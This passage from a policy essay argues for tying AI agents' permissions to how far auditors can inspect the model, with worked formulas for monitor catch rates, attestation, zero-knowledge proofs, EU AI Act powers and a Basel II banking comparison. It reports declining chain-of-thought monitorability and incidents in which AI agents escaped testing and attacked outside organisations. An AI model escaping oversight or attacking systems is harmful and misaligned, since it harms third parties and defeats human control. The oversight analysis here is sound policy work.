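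Architecture may also have contributed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) mentions speculation that Astra is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and so does more computation before producing each token. OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

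OpenAI's model card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and Google DeepMind acknowledges a decrease for Gemini 4 Argon.

Training may be able to restore some of the information that a model's written reasoning has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. In models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it, the method restored much of what a monitor could learn from it. In ordinary models, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. This could help the invoice company stop a bad payment, which requires only a good prediction. An investigator would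 also need to know what caused the payment, which the text may not show even when it predicts the payment.

### Permissions that shrink as models improve

If a company grants a permission because it can read an agent's reasoning, it may have to reduce that permission when a better model writes less. Suppose a monitor reads the invoice agent's chain of thought and blocks suspicious payments. Let a be the share of payments that would be wrong without the monitor, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and B the expected loss per payment that the company accepts. The highest safe limit on a payment is then

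L = B / (a(1 − d))

With B = €1 and a = 0.1%, the limit changes like this:

| Share of wrong payments the monitor catches | Highest limit per payment |
|---|---|
| 95% | €20,000 |
| 80% | €5,000 |
| 50% | €2,000 |
| None | €1,000 |

If the monitor's catch rate falls from 95% to 80%, the limit falls to a quarter of what it was, even though the agent makes no more mistakes. The company could keep the old limit if the new model made only a quarter as many mistakes. A newer model may well behave better, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the company would need good evidence of the improvement, and some of its evidence about mistakes may have come from the reasoning it can no longer read.

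The decline won't affect every task equally. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A clerk can decide in a few minutes whether to pay an invoice, so a model like Astra could probably do it without written reasoning. A fraud that took months to plan would be more likely to leave written reasoning that a monitor could read.

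A cap based on access would not reflect this change, because the three-level scale puts access to the chain of thought at level 1 whether the model writes ten pages or one line. A regulator could instead base the cap on how often monitors catch planted mistakes.

### How attestation works

A company that relies on an audit also needs to know that it is using the model the auditors examined. Trusted execution environments can establish this, even if the model runs on someone else's computers. The process varies between products, but is roughly as follows.

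1. The chip's manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and lets outsiders check the signatures it produces.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor measures the program it has loaded by calculating its hash, m. The program then calculates the hash of the model's weights, w.
3. An outsider sends the environment a new random number, r, so that nobody can reply with an old attestation.
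4. The processor signs m, w and r together. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The outsider checks the signature and the random number, then compares m with the hash of a program they trust and w with the hash of the model they expect.

The outsider, or someone they trust, needs to have reviewed the program, because a dishonest program could hash one model, run another, and still produce an attestation with a valid signature. The program should also measure the model's instructions and safety filters, because the same weights can behave quite differently with different instructions. A large model may need many chips, and the outsider has to check all of them.

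The same process can protect the weights during an inspection. The developer encrypts them and releases the key only to an environment whose attestation shows that it is running the agreed program. The auditor's analysis runs inside that environment, and the program lets only certain results out. Without a limit on how much data the program releases, an auditor could copy the model out piece by piece. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. If the program releases at most one megabyte a day, copying the model would take about 550 years.

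Evaluators in the August 2026 pilot on a small Gemini model only sent prompts, so the pilot didn't include this kind of analysis. A similar trial with activations or gradients would better test whether secure hardware can support deep inspection.

### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation can make a test result more trustworthy, although it can't show that a model behaves well. The environment could sign a statement that a particular program ran 10,000 forged invoices through the model, which rejected 9,900 of them. The invoice company would then know that nobody had made up the score or tested a different model. The company would still have to judge whether fraudsters were likely to send it similar invoices.

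Attestation also lets the company notice an update without waiting for an announcement. But the company can't tell from the hash whether the update is minor, because changing a single weight alters the hash as much as months of retraining would.

All this depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and the hardware. A developer often controls the machines that run its models, so an outsider who suspects the developer also has to consider physical tampering. At the highest assurance level, inspectors take apart samples of the hardware to check for tampering.

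### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. It relies on mathematics rather than on trust in the chip. A developer could publish a commitment to a model, which is a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the developer could supply a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. The invoice company could check the proof without seeing the weights.

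Producing such proofs takes a lot of computing. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues published a system called zkLLM that took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proofs for the company's 200 daily invoices would take about 50 hours of computing. Proving may have become faster since then, but leading models are much larger. For now, the company would more plausibly ask for proofs of a few important payments, or of a model's score on an agreed test. Like an attestation, a proof wouldn't show that the model had made the right decision.

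Zero-knowledge proofs are also poorly suited to open-ended inspection. The developer and the auditor have to specify a calculation before anyone can prove its result, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault chooses each test based on the result of the last one.

### Secure access for outside assessors

Tlaie and Farrell compare testing a model only through its outputs to doing biology without a microscope. But they accept that giving remote evaluators deeper access exposes developers to model theft and other attacks, including by states. They propose first classifying possible attackers by their abilities and intentions, then combining technical, physical and legal protections suited to those attackers.

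They also match each inspection method to the degree of access it needs. An evaluator who can see the activations of one layer may be able to use a sparse autoencoder, but needs more access to trace a computation through the model. A secure interface could therefore give partial access to the internals, releasing only what a particular method needs.

Tlaie and Farrell group the technical protections under five aims. The questions and tools in the table illustrate how each aim might apply to an audit of the model behind the invoice agent.

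| Aim | Question in the audit | Tool that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Can the auditor analyse the weights without getting a copy? | Trusted execution environment |
| Output privacy | Could the results reveal the weights or the training data? | Limits on results, or added random noise |
| Input verification | Is this the model that customers use? | Attestation that includes the model's hash |
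| Output verification | Did the agreed analysis really produce these results? | Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof |
| Flow governance | Who can approve an analysis or release its results? | Keys that require both parties' consent |

Secure hardware helps with most of these aims, but people still have to settle the last one. If the developer can refuse any analysis it dislikes, an auditor may have secure access to very little. Tlaie and Farrell propose adding confidentiality agreements and other contracts, and having national authorities certify or accredit evaluators. Accreditation could at least stop a developer from rejecting evaluators as unqualified whenever it expected unfavorable findings.

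Their argument for deeper access is too optimistic in one respect. They suggest that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how anyone deploys it, but they also accept that the same model can behave very differently in different applications. An auditor who studied the invoice model in a secure environment might find that it can write a convincing fraudulent email, but would also need to know whether the company had given the agent an email account.

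In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but did not think it was feasible yet. By October 2026, METR's staff had desks at Anthropic. Remote access is still useful because evaluators in other countries can use it and a developer has limited desk space. But an evaluator who works through a secure environment sees only the files that the developer loads into it, and can't ask an engineer in person why a week of logs is missing.

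## How a cap would change what developers and regulators do

An inspection cap would give developers a commercial reason to let auditors inspect more of their systems, since customers could then give agents wider permissions. Developers would have much less reason to offer access that the cap didn't take into account.

### Access on paper

The top level of the illustrative cap requires full activations and gradients for more than 20 business days. A developer could meet that requirement but provide only enough computing power to examine 1,000 conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 will contain it. With enough computing power for 100,000 conversations, that chance falls below 0.01%, though both arrangements meet the requirement. The developer could also leave its code undocumented, or refer every question to an engineer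 who takes a week to reply.

Rules can forbid some of this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the EU may inspect AI models, bars technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It also lets the European Commission specify how fast the access must be and how much work it must support. But somebody then has to judge whether a constraint materially impedes the evaluation, so a simple list of access rights is no longer enough to apply the rule.

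Businesses that use agents could get around a cap too. If the invoice agent may only draft payments, the company could write a ten-line program that sends every draft to the bank, so the agent would in practice pay suppliers without having permission to. If the agent may pay €500 a day, the company could run 20 copies and pay €10,000 a day. A workable cap would have to cover all the copies together and any software that acts on their output, and an auditor can't check either of these by studying only the model.

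A regulator could avoid some of these problems by raising the cap as outside auditors find a larger share of planted faults. Developers would then have a reason to build better inspection tools, although those tools would probably work best on planted faults.

### Secrets, security and staff

Developers would have to weigh the extra sales against some real costs. An outsider with access to the weights might copy them, or might be tricked by someone who wants them. If n people have access and each has a chance x of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

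1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

Suppose 200 employees have access to a model's weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then 18.1%. Giving six outside assessors the same access would raise it to 18.6%, if they were as trustworthy as the employees. A small team therefore adds little risk if the developer screens it as carefully as its own staff and keeps the weights on its own machines. Sending copies to 20 audit firms would be much more dangerous, because the developer doesn't control those firms' security.

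The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, but also to limit the number of people who can reach unreleased weights through an unprotected interface. Both requests are sensible, but a developer that doesn't want outside evaluators can cite the second as a reason to restrict their access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. It proposes shared terms for levels of access, so that developers and evaluators can agree on what they are trying to secure.

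Trade secrets would be harder to protect if only a few firms could do the audits, because the same people would inspect several competitors and remember what they learned from each.

Inspections also take up the developer's staff time. If five engineers each spend 20 business days on every inspection and the developer releases eight updates a year, that comes to 800 working days a year, or more than three full-time engineers. That is a tiny share of a leading developer's staff but more than a tenth of a 30-person company. The audit fee is also harder for a small developer to afford, since a $1 million audit costs $10,000 per customer if the developer has only 100 business customers.

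### Auditors and their clients

In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a group that campaigns for AI laws, compares this with financial auditing, where firms stake their reputation on a client's accounts. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The example only partly supports relying on reputation, since the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen. Investors also found out about Enron fairly soon, whereas a hidden fault in a model could go unnoticed for years.

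An auditor might be tempted to overlook different things under each rule. Under the cap, permission ≤ f(access), the verdict doesn't affect the agent's permissions, so the developer has less reason to press for a favorable one. It would mainly want the auditor to certify that the access was complete. Under the rival rule, permission ≤ g(evidence), the verdict determines what the developer's customers can do, and the auditor's next contract may depend on it. Having developers pay their auditors is therefore a bigger problem under the rival rule than under the cap.

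The EU can avoid the problem by appointing its own experts. The European Commission must then consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether they had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. This is much better than letting the developer choose. But several of the most experienced assessors now have agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI, so a strict reading of the 12-month test could exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

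### Models that anyone can download

Under a cap, an open-weight model could reach the top level without its developer hosting any auditors, if the developer also published the training data and internal test results.

A cap is harder to enforce on an open model once it has been released. If auditors find a backdoor in a closed model, the developer can withdraw the model, and the invoice agent will stop paying that day. The developer of an open model can publish a warning and a corrected version, but the old copies remain on other people's computers. Users can also train away the model's refusals, and then nobody has inspected the model they are running. A law could still require the invoice company to observe the cap, and the bank could still enforce a daily limit, but neither would restrain a fraudster running the same weights at home.

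In 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, also placed AI models along a gradient of access, from fully closed to fully open. It concluded that risk generally rises with openness. This need not contradict the reasoning behind a cap, because the think tank was concerned with what the public could do with a model, while a cap would allow a model more permissions when inspectors can learn more about it. The developer of a closed model can give inspectors more access without giving the public any, whereas publishing the weights gives both groups more access.

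A cap could allow for this with a second limit. As an illustration, the rule might become

permission ≤ the lower of f(access) and k(control)

where k depends on how reliably someone can enforce the agent's limits and withdraw its permissions. It should depend on the particular use, because the invoice company can keep an open model on a locked-down server and have the bank restrict its payments. Without something like k, a developer that couldn't afford auditors could qualify its customers' agents for the top level by publishing everything. Even with k, the rule doesn't address what strangers do with the weights. A government worried about that has to decide whether the developer may publish them at all.

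### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against any company that offers one there, wherever it is based. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Three articles in the European Commission's published text set out the main steps. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the system and notes that developers can be fined for not answering or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, which are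 large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

Under the July regulation, those other means can include access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging of the inspectors' activity, so that the developer doesn't learn their test questions. As written, these powers go further than any of the autumn's voluntary agreements with embedded evaluators.

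Under *Article 93*, the Commission can, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a developer to comply with its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.

The AI Act works in almost the opposite way to a cap, which would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone until inspectors had enough access to its internals. A developer doesn't need the Commission to inspect a model before selling it, and the Commission can step in when it has grounds for concern. The Act's measures also apply to the model as a product and don't set what one company's agent may do with a bank account.

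The Act comes closest to a cap when a developer refuses access. The Commission can fine the developer for the refusal alone. The July regulation also allows urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A refusal might count as the breach, but the Commission would still have to show urgency and take a decision. Under a cap, the system would lack the permission from the start.

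### "Appropriate" access in the code of practice

The voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. Signatories agree to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access to their models, including activations, gradients, next-word scores and the chain of thought "as appropriate". What is appropriate depends on the risk and the evaluation method, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about almost any access beyond an API.

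A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the signatory looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This resembles the evidence rule more than the cap, because missing inspection counts against the model but good evidence of another kind could outweigh it.

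Two other parts of the code come close to linking permissions with inspection. Its list of possible sources of risk includes a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight, and a lack of explainability or transparency. An inspection cap would mainly involve these factors, but no provision makes one depend on another. The code also relaxes some duties for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", provided the developer has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. However, the code assumes that developers have this visibility into every model they made themselves, so in practice the condition doesn't restrict a developer comparing two of its own models.

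### Internal models and the research exemption

The first serious test of these powers concerns models that were not on sale. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

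The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, Euronews (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers contested the Act's reach. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

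Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models may fall under the Act even if a company never releases them to the public. This matters for the Hugging Face case because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that existed only inside the company. Under the code of practice, signatories should describe how they have used a model internally, including to develop or oversee other models. But the description is due before the model goes on the market, so the requirement might never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

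If the exemption does cover such models, the EU's inspection powers will be weakest where models may have the widest permissions. A company could give an internal agent control over its training code without the inspection it would face for a chatbot. A cap that applied only to products would also leave internal agents uncovered.

### State laws in the United States

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since policymakers could entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by acting too late. The report adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and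 that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The Transparency Coalition reports that California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and that the state's AB 1405 creates a state register and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

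These laws may produce the auditors and standards that a cap would need. But as Ziosi and colleagues and the Transparency Coalition describe them, none makes an agent's permissions depend on how far anyone can inspect its model's internals. In Illinois, for example, a developer has to undergo the audit whether its agents read invoices or run a bank.

### A precedent from banking

Banking has tried something similar to a reward for inspection. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The usual international minimum works out as

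capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

The Basel I agreement of 1988 set risk weights by a few broad categories and gave an ordinary company loan a weight of 100%. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks either keep a standard approach much like the old one or calculate risk weights from their own models of how likely each borrower was to default.

Supervisors inspected these models before a bank could use them. A bank had to show that it had used a model for its own lending decisions for at least three years, and that the model did not over- or underpredict defaults. The rules also provided for on-site audits and annual checks. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, once they were comfortable with each.

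Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this gradual approval to study what the models did. Of 1,603 German banks in their sample, only 45 adopted the new approach, but those 45 made about half of the loans. For several years each of them had some loans under approved models and others still waiting. The averages for 2008 to 2012 were:

| | Loans under approved models | Loans under the standard approach |
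|---|---|---|
| Bank's estimate of the chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Actual loss rate | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

At these weights, a bank needed €49,280 of capital for a €1 million loan under the standard approach and €39,200, about a fifth less, under an approved model, although losses were much the same under both.

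The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two banks in the same year, with one loan under an approved model and the other not. Both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of default, but the estimates were lower and less accurate when they affected the bank's capital. Overall, estimates from the approved models were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates, a large error when the average estimate was 1.8%.

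The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk and weren't just unlucky. They might have charged more because they faced less competition for those loans. But the gap was widest where a slightly lower estimate saved the most capital, especially where the rules gave banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues (2022), in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, conclude that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

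### What carries over to AI

Supervisors had access to the banks' models and could visit the banks and refuse approval, but the estimates they approved were still too low. A bank could have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and it knew its borrowers better than any supervisor did. A leading AI model has far more parameters, and its developer also knows more about it than a regulator does.

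The study is only partly an argument against the inspection cap, f, because capital under Basel II depended on an estimate of risk, which makes that scheme closer to the evidence rule, g. A developer that wanted wider permissions for its agents could choose favourable tests, just as a bank could choose a favourable estimate. Access is harder to misreport, since auditors know whether they have received the weights. In this respect f resembles the broad categories of Basel I, which were easy to check but only loosely related to risk. Regulators introduced the internal models because those categories treated very different loans alike.

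In a later review, Behn and colleagues (2025) see advantages in simpler measures such as a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total lending relative to its capital, regardless of how risky each loan is. The nearest equivalent for the invoice agent is the bank's €500 daily limit, which the developer can't raise by changing what it reports about the model.

The banking study also had data that AI regulators will probably lack. Loans default often enough for researchers to compare thousands of predictions with the results. Serious AI faults may be so rare that a developer could understate their likelihood for years before anyone noticed. A regulator might threaten to punish any developer whose system turns out much worse than the developer claimed. This could work for common failures such as misread invoices, but it works badly for rare disasters, because a company responsible for one may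 already be bankrupt and unable to pay a fine.

Regulators could, however, copy the study's method by having two teams inspect the same model, with only one team working for the developer. A persistent gap between their findings would show how much working for the developer affected the results. This costs twice as much as one inspection, but a regulator could do it for a random sample of models.

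The German reform also helped large banks. The banks that could afford the approval process increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that stayed with the standard approach. A cap with expensive inspections could likewise leave the payment market to a few large developers, and one shared fault would then affect more companies.

### Queues, rivals and exceptions

Even an honest developer might have to wait for an inspection. Ten developers that each update a model every six weeks produce about 87 updates a year. A team that spends 20 business days on each update can inspect 12 or 13 a year, so a regulator would need seven teams to keep up. With four teams, it would fall behind by about 37 updates a year. A three-year trial period like the banks' would not work, because most models would be obsolete before they qualified.

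Regulators would hire from the same small group of people as the companies they inspect. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI.

A queue gives everyone a reason to ask for exceptions. The invoice company can see a competitor abroad whose agent already pays suppliers, and the developer can threaten to launch its next product elsewhere. Behn and colleagues note in their 2025 review that national bank regulators balance stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. From the start, regulators set the Basel II formula so that banks would need less capital if they adopted internal models. An AI regulator might similarly set the ceilings too high to persuade developers to open their systems to inspection.

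Supporters of a cap have some good replies. A government can apply the rule to any agent used in its territory, as the EU applies its Act to foreign developers, so a company gains nothing in that market by moving its headquarters. The company would still be at a disadvantage in countries without a cap. The government can also require inspection only for the widest permissions. If only agents that pay freely needed level 3, most updates would not have to wait for inspection, and the invoice agent could keep drafting payments while it waited.

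One complaint is that too few people can do the inspections. Supporters can answer that demand would produce more inspectors, as the rules on company accounts created work for accountants. This is plausible over ten years but wouldn't help much in the first two. During that time, a regulator might let agents make small payments under a strict bank limit while they wait for inspection. That would make the cap much easier to live with, but the regulator would be accepting a limit on possible harm in place of access to the model, as the rival rule would have done from the beginning.
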